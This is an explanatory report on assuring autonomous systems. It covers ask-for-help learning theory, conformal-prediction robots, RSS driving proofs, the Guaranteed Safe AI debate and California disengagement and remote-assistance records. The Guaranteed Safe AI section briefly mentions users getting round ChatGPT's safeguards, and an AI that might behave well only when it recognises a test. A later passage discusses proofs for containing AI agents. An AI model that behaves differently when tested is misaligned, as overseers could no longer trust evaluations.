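### Avoiding catastrophe by asking

Determining how fast requests for help decline requires further assumptions about the world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. At each of $T$ steps, the agent either acts or asks a mentor. Every action has some chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent never observes these chances.

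Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be what the mentor would do there. The paper's assumption, local generalization, is that for some constant $L$

$$\left|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The extra risk from using the mentor's answer for $x'$ in situation $x$ is thus at most proportional to the distance between $x$ and $x'$. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all $T$ steps without a catastrophe, minus the agent's own. The paper aims to bring this regret to zero, because even a low average risk accumulates over many steps. A risk of 0.1% per step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

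Local generalization alone cannot guarantee that a learning system will ask for help only rarely. The paper proves that if the share of steps on which the system asks for help falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the maximum. For example, suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, $L$ is 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. Knowing which action is safe in one section does not help the system identify the safe action in the next.

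An agent that asks for help 1,000 times in a million steps gets information on at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions at an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each. Its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

The way out is to assume that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The agent has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class has to satisfy one of two conditions:

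- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, and it is 10 for the 1,024 kerb rules.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations to which it can assign two actions in every possible combination. In this case the situations must also be spread out somewhat, so that an adversary cannot keep choosing the exact points that confuse the learner.

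Under either condition, both the regret and the share of steps on which the system asks for help fall to zero as $T$ grows. The algorithm follows an ordinary learning method but asks for help whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. The learning method makes few mistakes, and those mistakes do little harm because the algorithm asks about unfamiliar situations.

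A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), proves a tighter upper limit on requests, although its limit on regret shrinks more slowly as $T$ grows. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the share of steps with a request shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. With $n=1$ and a million steps, the algorithm asks about 32,000 times at random, to keep learning, and a thousand or two more times because a situation is unfamiliar. If all the unspecified constants are 1 and logarithms are ignored, it makes about 32 mistakes, each adding at most 0.1% to the risk of catastrophe, for a total of at most about 3%, which is still a lot for an irreparable harm.

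Describing a situation with more numbers makes the decline extremely slow. These figures also set the constants to 1, so they show the pace of the decline and do not predict any real system:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a request over a million steps | Steps needed for a 1% share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

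A camera image contains millions of numbers. The agent could use a more compact description, but a street scene is unlikely to reduce to two or three numbers. The paper describes its limits as "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large. Starting the agent with a collection of earlier examples could help, since the algorithm learns everything by asking.

The sequel's larger contribution is to cover useful work as well as safety. In its example, an agent must choose between two unmarked actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help or prior knowledge, no agent can reliably choose well. Some earlier theories would count an agent that chose badly as a success because it did as well as possible from then on. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows their own path. They prove that the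 agent's average shortfall in reward and the share of steps on which it asks for help both fall to zero.

The guarantee compares the system with its mentor, so it doesn't protect against the mentor's mistakes. If a car had followed the remote worker's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, its regret would have been zero, because the mentor would have made the same mistake. The algorithm must also measure exactly how far each new situation is from earlier ones. The paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. When the detector fails, the system misses a need for help, and the proof no longer applies.

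### Robots that ask when several options look plausible

Another approach fixes a success rate and lets the amount of help vary. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that use a language model to plan. The model lists four possible next steps, adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and gives each option a probability. If only one option is plausible, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

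To decide what counts as plausible, Ren and colleagues used conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a model's unreliable confidence into sets of answers with a known success rate. It needs $n$ calibration cases for which people have marked the right option. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly. For a permitted failure rate $\varepsilon$, the method sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position

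$$r=\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is $\hat q$, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$.

With 400 cases and a permitted failure rate of 15%, $r$ is 341. If the 341st score is 0.93, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 7%. Suppose a user tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the model assigns a probability of 80% to the plastic bowl and 12% to the metal one. The robot asks for help because both options are above 7% and stay in the set.

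The new case comes from the same source as the 400 calibration cases, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is therefore 341/401, or just over 85%, however poor the model's probabilities are.

For the same reason, a small calibration set cannot support a very low failure rate. If $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(n+1)$, then $r$ is $n+1$, but there are only $n$ scores, so the robot has to keep every option and ask every time. With 400 cases, this happens at any failure rate below about 0.25%, because the new case has a 1 in 401 chance of being harder than all of them. A failure rate of one in a million would require at least 999,999 cases. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 multi-step cases, so at that rate, labelling that many would take about 10,000 hours.

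The 85% is also an average over all the calibration sets that Ren and colleagues might have collected. With 400 cases, about one set in a hundred would leave the robot with a true success rate below 81%. To be 99% sure of reaching 85% with the set they had, they had to calibrate for a failure rate of about 11% instead of 15%. At that level of confidence, 400 cases cannot support a failure rate below about 1.1%, by the same arithmetic that limits what failure-free trials can show.

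For tasks with several steps, the method scores each calibration task by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. These are some of the results, with a robot arm sorting toy food and a mobile robot in an office kitchen:

| Experiment | Target success | Correct plan | Task completed | Help |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sorting, asking for help | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
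| Sorting, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, asking for help | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, GPT-3.5 as the planner | 85% | 87% | not tested | 86% |

The plans met their targets, but the system asked for help in most trials. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because it couldn't always carry out its plans, as the guarantee assumes it can. The weaker GPT-3.5 met the same planning target by asking more often. The method therefore gives little guidance on how many helpers to employ. It keeps the average number of options small if the model's probabilities are accurate, but choosing takes a person's attention whether there are two options or four.

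These are results for 2023 models, and later work has mostly tried to reduce the asking:

- The planner in *Introspective Planning* (2024) retrieves a similar worked example and reasons about which actions are feasible before it chooses. It outperformed other conformal methods, but was still more cautious than the same planner without the guarantee.
- A system called LAP takes account of whether the robot can actually perform each action, which led to fewer questions, according to *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024).
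- *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model itself to produce smaller sets.
- In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), a robot in a team can ask another robot as well as a person, so some requests never reach a human.

Asking for help too often remains a problem. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) notes that poor scores produce sets too large to be informative, which leads to needless requests. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) applied the method to groups of language models that debate exam questions, and most of the law questions went to human review. Its guarantee holds if the number of debate rounds is fixed in advance, but not if the system stops as soon as one answer remains.

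In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) tested the decision to ask for help on complete tasks. Their robots use models that turn images and instructions directly into movements, and a second component estimates how far each movement is from what an expert would do. The robot asks for help when this estimate exceeds a threshold. For each candidate threshold, the method runs the calibration tasks from start to finish and counts the failures, including those caused by execution errors.

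With 20 candidate thresholds, 100 calibration tasks and a permitted failure rate of 10%, a threshold passes only if at most two tasks fail. Up to four failures would be acceptable with one candidate, but with 20, a bad one has more chances to pass by luck. These figures assume an overall 5% chance of passing any bad threshold. In simulated tasks, the method raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over a robot that never asked for help, and met its target in most settings.

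Liu and colleagues choose the threshold with the fewest requests during calibration among those that pass the failure-rate test. The failure rate therefore has a statistical guarantee, but the request rate is an estimate. One could test a limit on requests in a similar way, but perhaps no threshold would pass both tests.

### Comparing the guarantees

| Result | What it limits | Where the limit applies | Main conditions |
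|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Total requests, with no mistakes | Any sequence of cases | The true rule is among the candidates |
| Cohen and Hutter | Probability of a request, which falls to zero | The long run, with no date | The true world and the mentor's policy are on the agent's lists |
| Plaut and colleagues | Share of steps with a request | Runs of any length, up to unspecified constants | Local generalization, a learnable mentor and exact distances |
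| Ren and colleagues | Share of tasks that fail | Average over tasks like those in the calibration set | Truthful helpers and plans the robot can carry out |

On the evening of the San Francisco power cut, Li and colleagues' limit would have held if the right rule for dark traffic lights had been among the candidates. Cohen and Hutter's result gives no limit for any particular evening. Ren and colleagues' guarantee would not have held if the calibration cases had included no power cuts, and the cars might then have asked too often or too rarely.

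Even a low limit on total requests would not have been enough to plan staffing for the control room. Suppose the 829 cars in the area shared everything they learned, so that one answer about dark signals would serve them all. If every car reached a dark signal before the first answer came back, there would still be 829 requests. This problem doesn't arise in Li and colleagues' proof because each answer arrives before the next case.

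*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system answers questions with a language model and can pass them to human experts, who have limited capacity and reply after a delay. The system learns how far to trust the model at each of $K$ levels of confidence, and considers the experts' queue when deciding whether to defer. Over $T$ questions, the loss from its imperfect decisions grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{KT}$, so the average loss per question falls to zero. But such a system may defer less when the queue is long, so a drop in requests could mean only that the experts were busy.

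## What does a proof of safe behaviour leave unproved?

A limit on requests for help does not show that a car drives safely when nobody is helping it, so some engineers try to prove something about the driving itself. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the Israeli company Mobileye, the simplest of which covers following another car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) prove in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a car obeying these rules never causes a collision, provided that its sensors work and other road users stay within certain limits.

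### The safe following distance

Suppose the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to react, may still be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes. RSS requires a gap large enough for both cars to stop without touching:

$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the reaction time, $a$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration, $b_r$ is the weakest braking it can count on, and $b_f$ is the hardest braking of the car in front. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. With both cars at 25 metres per second (56 mph), a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 behind and 8 in front, the terms are:

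| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---:|
| $v_r\rho$ | Travel at the current speed while reacting | 12.5 m |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ | Extra travel if the car is accelerating | 0.4 m |
| $(v_r+a\rho)^2/2b_r$ | Braking from 26.5 metres per second to a stop | 87.8 m |
| $-v_f^2/2b_f$ | Travel of the car in front as it brakes | −39.1 m |
| **Required gap** | | **61.6 m** |

If the gap becomes too short, the rear car has half a second to react and must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is long enough again. The proof works by induction over time. Two cars cannot collide without first getting too close, and the formula makes the minimum gap long enough for this response to prevent a collision. Afterwards, either the gap is long enough again or the rear car has stopped, and the same argument applies the next time they get too close.

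The proof does not supply the reaction time, the acceleration or the two braking figures. If the car in front can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the required gap is 69 metres. A rear car that kept only 62 metres could hit it at about 18 mph. If the rear car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared on a slippery road, it needs a gap of 149 metres.

The figure of 8 is a compromise between safety and usefulness, like the maximum acceleration in the proof about merging cars. Assuming that the car in front might stop dead would make the gap 101 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because traffic could not flow normally, and they want regulators to help choose reasonable values.

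The formula's proof also assumes that the car in front has the stronger brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the car behind does. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared follows a lorry that brakes at 4. The formula requires no gap between them, because the car can stop in a much shorter distance. But the lorry slows down while the car is still reacting, so without a gap the car would hit the lorry before stopping. The car needs a gap of at least 2.4 metres.

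Koopman and colleagues added a correction for such cases. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that cars following the RSS distance rule do not collide. This removes errors of reasoning, but the braking figures still have to come from outside the proof.

### Seeing the car in front

The formula also needs the distance to the car in front and its speed, and a perception system can get these wrong or miss the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for less than one accident from such errors per billion hours. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, so they propose that the car use three separate subsystems, based on different technologies such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), and follow the majority.

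Let $p$ be the probability that one subsystem overlooks a danger in an hour of driving, and suppose it is equally likely to report a danger that is not there. The majority is wrong only if two subsystems make the same kind of error together. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error, so

$$P(\text{dangerous error})\le 6cp^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if errors coincide no more often than they would by chance. In that case, each subsystem can make one error of each kind in about 77,000 hours and the car still meets the target. Recordings of the order of 100,000 hours are then enough to test the subsystems separately.

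The saving depends almost entirely on $c$. If 1% of the dangers one subsystem misses have a cause that makes a second subsystem miss them too, the two would fail together about once in 7.7 million hours, roughly 130 times the target rate. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 100,000 hours of recordings is just over 1%. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar and cameras fail for different reasons, and that in bad weather a camera tends to miss objects while lidar tends to report false ones. This is plausible, but they give no measurements of how often the errors coincide.

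### Collisions that the proof allows

A car surrounded by traffic cannot prevent other cars from hitting it, so Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) guarantees only that the car will not be responsible for a collision. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car can hit and injure the pedestrian without being responsible under the rules.

A collision can happen even when nobody has broken a rule. Suppose the car in front swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car. The car behind kept the required 62 metres from the car in front, but it may need 101 metres to stop. RSS lets the car behind assume that the driver in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead, because normal motorway driving would be impossible otherwise.

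### The risk that remains

For any period of driving,

$$P(\text{harm})\le P(\text{assumptions fail})+P(\text{harm while they hold}).$$

A proof can make the second term zero for the kinds of harm it covers, but the first term still has to be estimated from data.

Knowing that harm occurs no more often than the assumptions fail does not by itself reduce the amount of data needed. To show that harm occurs less than once in a million hours, one would have to show that the assumptions fail less than once in a million hours, which takes just as much driving. The advantage comes from estimating separately how often an assumption fails and how often such a failure leads to harm.

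Suppose a fleet drives for a million hours and records 100 occasions when the car in front braked harder than assumed. The 95% range for the rate is 81 to 122 per million hours. Most of these occasions are harmless, because the car behind can usually brake harder than the minimum and is rarely accelerating at that moment. Engineers run 1,000 replays of them on a test track or in simulation, and 10 end in a collision, which gives a range of 0.5% to 1.8%. Multiplying the two estimates gives about one collision per million hours, with a rough range of 0.4 to 2.2. The fleet's own collision record would be far less informative, because at that rate there is a 37% chance of no collisions in a million hours. However, the estimate depends on the replays resembling what happens on the road.

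The records also remain useful when the software changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to judging a car by its mileage because changing a single line of planning code would mean starting the count again. How hard other people brake depends much less on that code, and ordinary cars with suitable sensors can measure it too.

This works only if someone can see that an assumption has failed. Koopman and colleagues list events that would break the assumptions of RSS, including a boulder that falls in front of the leading car, sudden ice and overheated brakes. A car can record some of these failures much more easily than others:

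| Assumption | How it might fail | Can the car record the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| It reacts within 0.5 seconds | Its computer is overloaded | Yes, whenever it reacts |
| The car in front brakes at 8 or less | It has better tyres, or hits something | Yes, if the sensors are tracking it |
| Its own brakes can manage 4 or more | Ice, wet brakes or overheating | Only when it brakes hard |
| It detects the car in front | Fog or an unusual shape | Not with the sensors that missed it |
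| Its subsystems fail independently | One cause affects two of them | Yes in principle, but joint failures are very rare |

For reaction times and the braking of other cars, a proof lets the fleet count a more common event in place of a rare one. It helps much less with perception, because a car that fails to see an obstacle but avoids hitting it by luck will record an uneventful drive, even though it needed help. If two sensors share a weakness that shows up once in ten million hours, finding that weakness is about as hard as observing a crash that it causes.

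Engineers also cannot check an assumption that nobody has written down. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery. They found that papers often describe assumptions about sensing and perception too vaguely and rarely state assumptions about neural networks. Failures in these parts of a self-driving car are the hardest to notice.

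### Monitoring the assumptions

A car can also check its assumptions as it drives. Koopman and colleagues calculate that the safe gap at 25 metres per second is about 40 metres when both cars have good brakes and grip, but 695 metres when the car behind is on ice and the one in front is not. Keeping 695 metres on a dry summer day would be absurd, so they propose dividing the operating conditions into many small sets, proving a safe gap for each, and letting the car switch between them using weather reports, maps and its own sensors. In near-freezing weather, for example, it would switch to an icy set before reaching a bridge, even if its sensors had detected no ice.

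The proof then covers driving within each set but leaves uncertain whether the car has chosen the right one. If the car is still using the dry set when it meets ice, it keeps a distance of 40 metres when it needs 695. Koopman and colleagues do not measure how often this would happen.

When a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, the car can slow down, stop or ask a person for help. Asking is useful only if the person has time to respond. In the example above, the car comes to a stop about seven seconds after the one in front starts braking, and people need five to eight seconds to take control safely. The response to hard braking therefore has to be automatic. A remote worker could help with a frozen bridge ten minutes ahead.

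Monitoring also creates work for people. If a monitor correctly reports 100 failures per million hours but also gives a false alarm every 1,000 hours, it produces 1,100 alerts per million hours, 1,000 of them false. Alerts may also arrive all at once, because one cold night can invalidate the assumption about road grip for an entire fleet. A proof that makes driving safer can therefore increase the number of people who have to stand by to help.

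### The dispute over general AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a design with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

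The result can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, so the approach does not require absolute certainty. In RSS, the world model consists of the laws of motion and the assumed limits on braking and acceleration, and the specification is that the car must not cause a collision.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. An AI that could recognise a test might also behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a million miles without an intervention by a test driver is evidence of a low failure rate, but only in the same conditions. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. This is a fair criticism of relying on mileage, but the same change could also invalidate a proof, for example if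 drivers began cutting in more closely.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough to prove much about it. Engineers used formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

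Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are much harder to model than a landing. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even if a proof were valid, a buyer could not easily confirm that the machine in front of them was the one the proof described.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach by arguing that a model can be imprecise as long as it errs on the safe side. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell and reject every doubtful case, even though this would also block some useful gene therapies. RSS involves a similar trade-off, since assuming harder braking requires a longer gap. But a cautious model still has to include every route to harm.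 Dickson had also mentioned using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which a check on how viruses enter cells would not catch.

The defence also relies on monitoring. If observations depart from the model, a simpler backup controller takes over, so the proof only has to show, a few steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system to safety. The guarantee depends on assumptions, and monitoring can reveal when they fail, so a critic commenting on the post was mistaken to call monitoring pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

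Another commenter asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology that errs on the safe side. This is a more serious problem for AI systems that talk to people, and the post does not solve it. It calls natural language too open for the approach and recommends using it on electricity grids and supply chains instead. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similar view of the limits in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supporting formal verification as one method among several but criticising papers that claim too much for it.

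The main British programme based on these ideas has since turned towards software. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann judged timely international agreement less likely and made cybersecurity the first application. The programme also moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building proof tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to unexpectedly fast progress in general AI.

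Software is a sensible place to start because a program's code already describes precisely what it does, although someone still has to specify what it should do. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software, including software on a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Energy and transport remain on ARIA's list, but the applications chosen so far support Dickson's view that physical systems are much harder.

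### Cheap proofs

Formal verification of software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. A computer can check the proofs, though they are too long for anyone to read in full.

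Mathematics has changed just as quickly. OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" in finite time. It also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step (release discussed in Cook, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, 2026). About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

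Dickson had expected AI to help prove theorems, but thought it would give major help with serious AI threats only once it became superintelligent, if at all. In software security, that help has come much sooner. It is harder to say whether AI will also make it easy to build an accurate model of a physical system and choose the right specification.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that those tasks are now the bottleneck. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to translate the company's agent software into Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it does not prove the software correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification.

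The Navier-Stokes result illustrates the difference. When a solution blows up, the fluid's speed in the equations grows without limit, which no real fluid can do. The proof is correct, but the equations must stop describing a real fluid before that point. Only experiments can show how closely the equations match a real fluid until then.

A computer-checked proof of the RSS distance rule is equally valid with a braking limit of 8 or 10 metres per second squared, so choosing between them requires measurements of real cars. When proofs take less work, engineers can practically prove a safe gap for thousands of combinations of speed, tyres and weather, but they still have to measure how often a car mistakes one combination for another.

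The same limit applies to AI software agents. Containing AI agents is among the aims of eight new projects, which share £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. A proof could show that, if the hardware works as specified, the software around an agent blocks all network access, whatever the agent tries. An operator could then stop watching for that failure. But if the agent can send emails, the proof would have to define a harmful email, and whether a message does harm depends partly on who reads it and what they do next.

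## What do fleet records say about how often people step in?

A proof about a self-driving car still needs measurements from the road, and California published the best-known set for twelve years. From 2014, the state required companies testing these cars to report their disengagements and the miles they drove. The reports show how often people took control during tests, but they contain very little about the remote staff who help driverless cars today. Figures on that work have reached the public mainly through press reports, company statements and letters to a US senator.

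### What California counted

The former rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, applied to a car with a safety driver when the car left autonomous mode because of a detected failure in its technology, or when safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. For a car with nobody at the wheel, a disengagement meant switching off the technology because the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

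Companies filed reports once a year. For each disengagement, they stated the type of road, whether a driver was present, and whether the technology, the driver, a remote operator or a passenger started it. They also had to explain the cause in plain language and list each car's autonomous miles by month.

Deciding whether safety required a takeover takes judgement. Suppose a test car stops behind a parked van and the safety driver steers round it after ten seconds. One company might report a planning failure, while another might decide that the driver was only being considerate to the traffic behind. Teams did differ in what they reported, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019).

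The explanations often gave too little detail to settle such questions. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed 6,584 disengagements from the 2023 reports and found only 312 distinct descriptions, because each company reused its own stock phrases. Ward also reviews an earlier study of the data up to 2020, which found that test drivers had started 80% of disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. Another study in the review tried to turn the reports into virtual test scenarios, but many reports lacked enough detail to reconstruct what had happened.

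The reports also left out a lot of driving. Companies did not have to include driving on private roads, in other states, in simulations or with systems below Level 3, the lowest level at which a car does all the driving for part of a trip. Most importantly, they did not have to report disengagements under deployment permits, which allow commercial service, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), released that February with the last set of reports.

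The amount of testing varied widely from year to year:

| Reporting year (December to November) | Test miles | Of which driverless |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 9,068,861 | 3,267,792 |
| 2024 | 4,498,066 | 552,895 |
| 2025 | more than 9 million | 4,192,000 |

The 2023 figures come from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), and the 2024 figures come from the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The driverless total for 2025 comes from the California Assembly Transportation Committee, which also reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in total between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies together drove about 23 million test miles in the three reporting years. Even if Waymo had driven all of them, the disengagement reports would still leave out at least 37 million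 of its miles.

As a company moved from testing to commercial service, its driving therefore disappeared from the record. The reports covered driving with a safety driver present but mostly missed driving after remote staff had replaced the safety driver.

### Miles per disengagement

Companies and journalists usually divided the miles by the number of disengagements. These examples all go back to the state's data:

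| Company | Year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cruise | 2017 | 127,516 | 105 | 1,214 |
| Nuro | 2019 | 68,762 | 34 | 2,022 |
| Nuro | 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo | 2020 | about 629,000 | 21 | 29,945 |
| Waymo | 2021 | about 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 |
| Waymo | 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
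| Zoox | 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, published by Consumer Watchdog, a Californian campaign group. The Cruise figures are from The Robot Report, and Nuro's 2019 figures are from thevergetoday. Waymo's rate for 2020 is from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, and its event counts for 2020 and 2021 are from techyes.

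The three companies' test miles for 2025 add up to 4.7 million, which is close to the state's total for cars with a safety driver, so the table's 2025 rates probably exclude driverless testing.

Waymo's disengagements were almost four times as frequent in 2021 as in 2020, which the company attributed to introducing a new vehicle. Nuro's disengagement rate roughly tripled in 2025, while it was preparing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Consumer Watchdog called it frightening that Uber would put such technology on the road. A change of vehicle may also explain part of Nuro's increase, but the totals are not enough to confirm this.

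Small counts also make the highest miles-per-disengagement figures imprecise. If Zoox's 20 disengagements followed a Poisson process, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. The California DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies, though people used them mainly for that purpose.

### How Cruise's two records fit together

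Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was one of the two leaders in the 2020 reports. Its test cars drove 28,520 miles per disengagement, according to Crowe. Three years later, two people familiar with its operations told the New York Times that workers intervened to assist its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles (quoted in Nexa, 2023). Cruise confirmed a figure at the upper end of that range, according to the title of Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*.

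At the rate in the Times, a car covering 28,520 miles would have had between 5,700 and 11,400 contacts with remote staff. Both records can be right, because a car that receives advice stays in autonomous mode as long as the software does the steering and braking. The California DMV's *Express Terms*, the text of the state's 2026 rules, describes a remote assistant as someone who can advise a car in "a situation it cannot manage". A car can therefore be unable to continue alone and still have no disengagement.

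The remote figure also counted requests. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, explained that it measured how often cars started a remote session, and that the cars resolved many sessions before a human looked. The Times had written that the workers intervened. People must have helped less often than the figure suggested, but Vogt did not say how often.

He said Cruise's cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time on average in complex urban areas, according to Teslarati. If the cars averaged 10 mph and started a session every four to five miles, sessions began 24 to 30 minutes apart and lasted between about 30 and 70 seconds. That is a plausible amount of time for a person to look at the car's surroundings and respond.

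Vogt added that this was already low enough that reducing it further would not save a huge amount of money. A request rate therefore depends partly on how much it costs to ask for help. A company with staff available may let its cars request help even in slightly uncertain situations, so the rate can stay high even as the software improves.

The two records also came from different cars. A safety driver who sees a test car hesitate can take over before it needs remote help, but the driverless cars in San Francisco had nobody on board to do this. Cruise is not among the companies Ward lists as having reports in the 2023 disengagement data. It may have reported no disengagements in the same year that its cars were contacting staff every few miles.

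Staffing figures for Cruise varied just as widely. The Times reported 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, while the company said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. For 100 cars, the company's ratio means five to seven assistants at a time. Filling those posts day and night takes 21 to 28 people working 40-hour weeks. The Times figure would mean 150 workers, so unless one of the ratios was wrong, most of them must have done work other than remote assistance.

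If cars need help for 2% to 4% of driving time, an assistant covering 15 to 20 cars would be busy for 30% to 80% of a shift. Cruise's staffing was consistent with its own account of the workload, but it left little room for a surge in requests.

Counts of disengagements and remote sessions left out what San Francisco's officials saw on the streets. By 16 August 2023, the city had processed 431 reports of incidents involving driverless Cruise cars (City and County of San Francisco, 2023). Some cars had stopped in traffic lanes for no apparent reason and stayed there for minutes or hours. Others had failed to give way to emergency vehicles or buses. Residents and city employees supplied the reports, so the total depends on who saw an incident and chose to report it, but not on Cruise's definition of a problem.

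### Waymo's staffing

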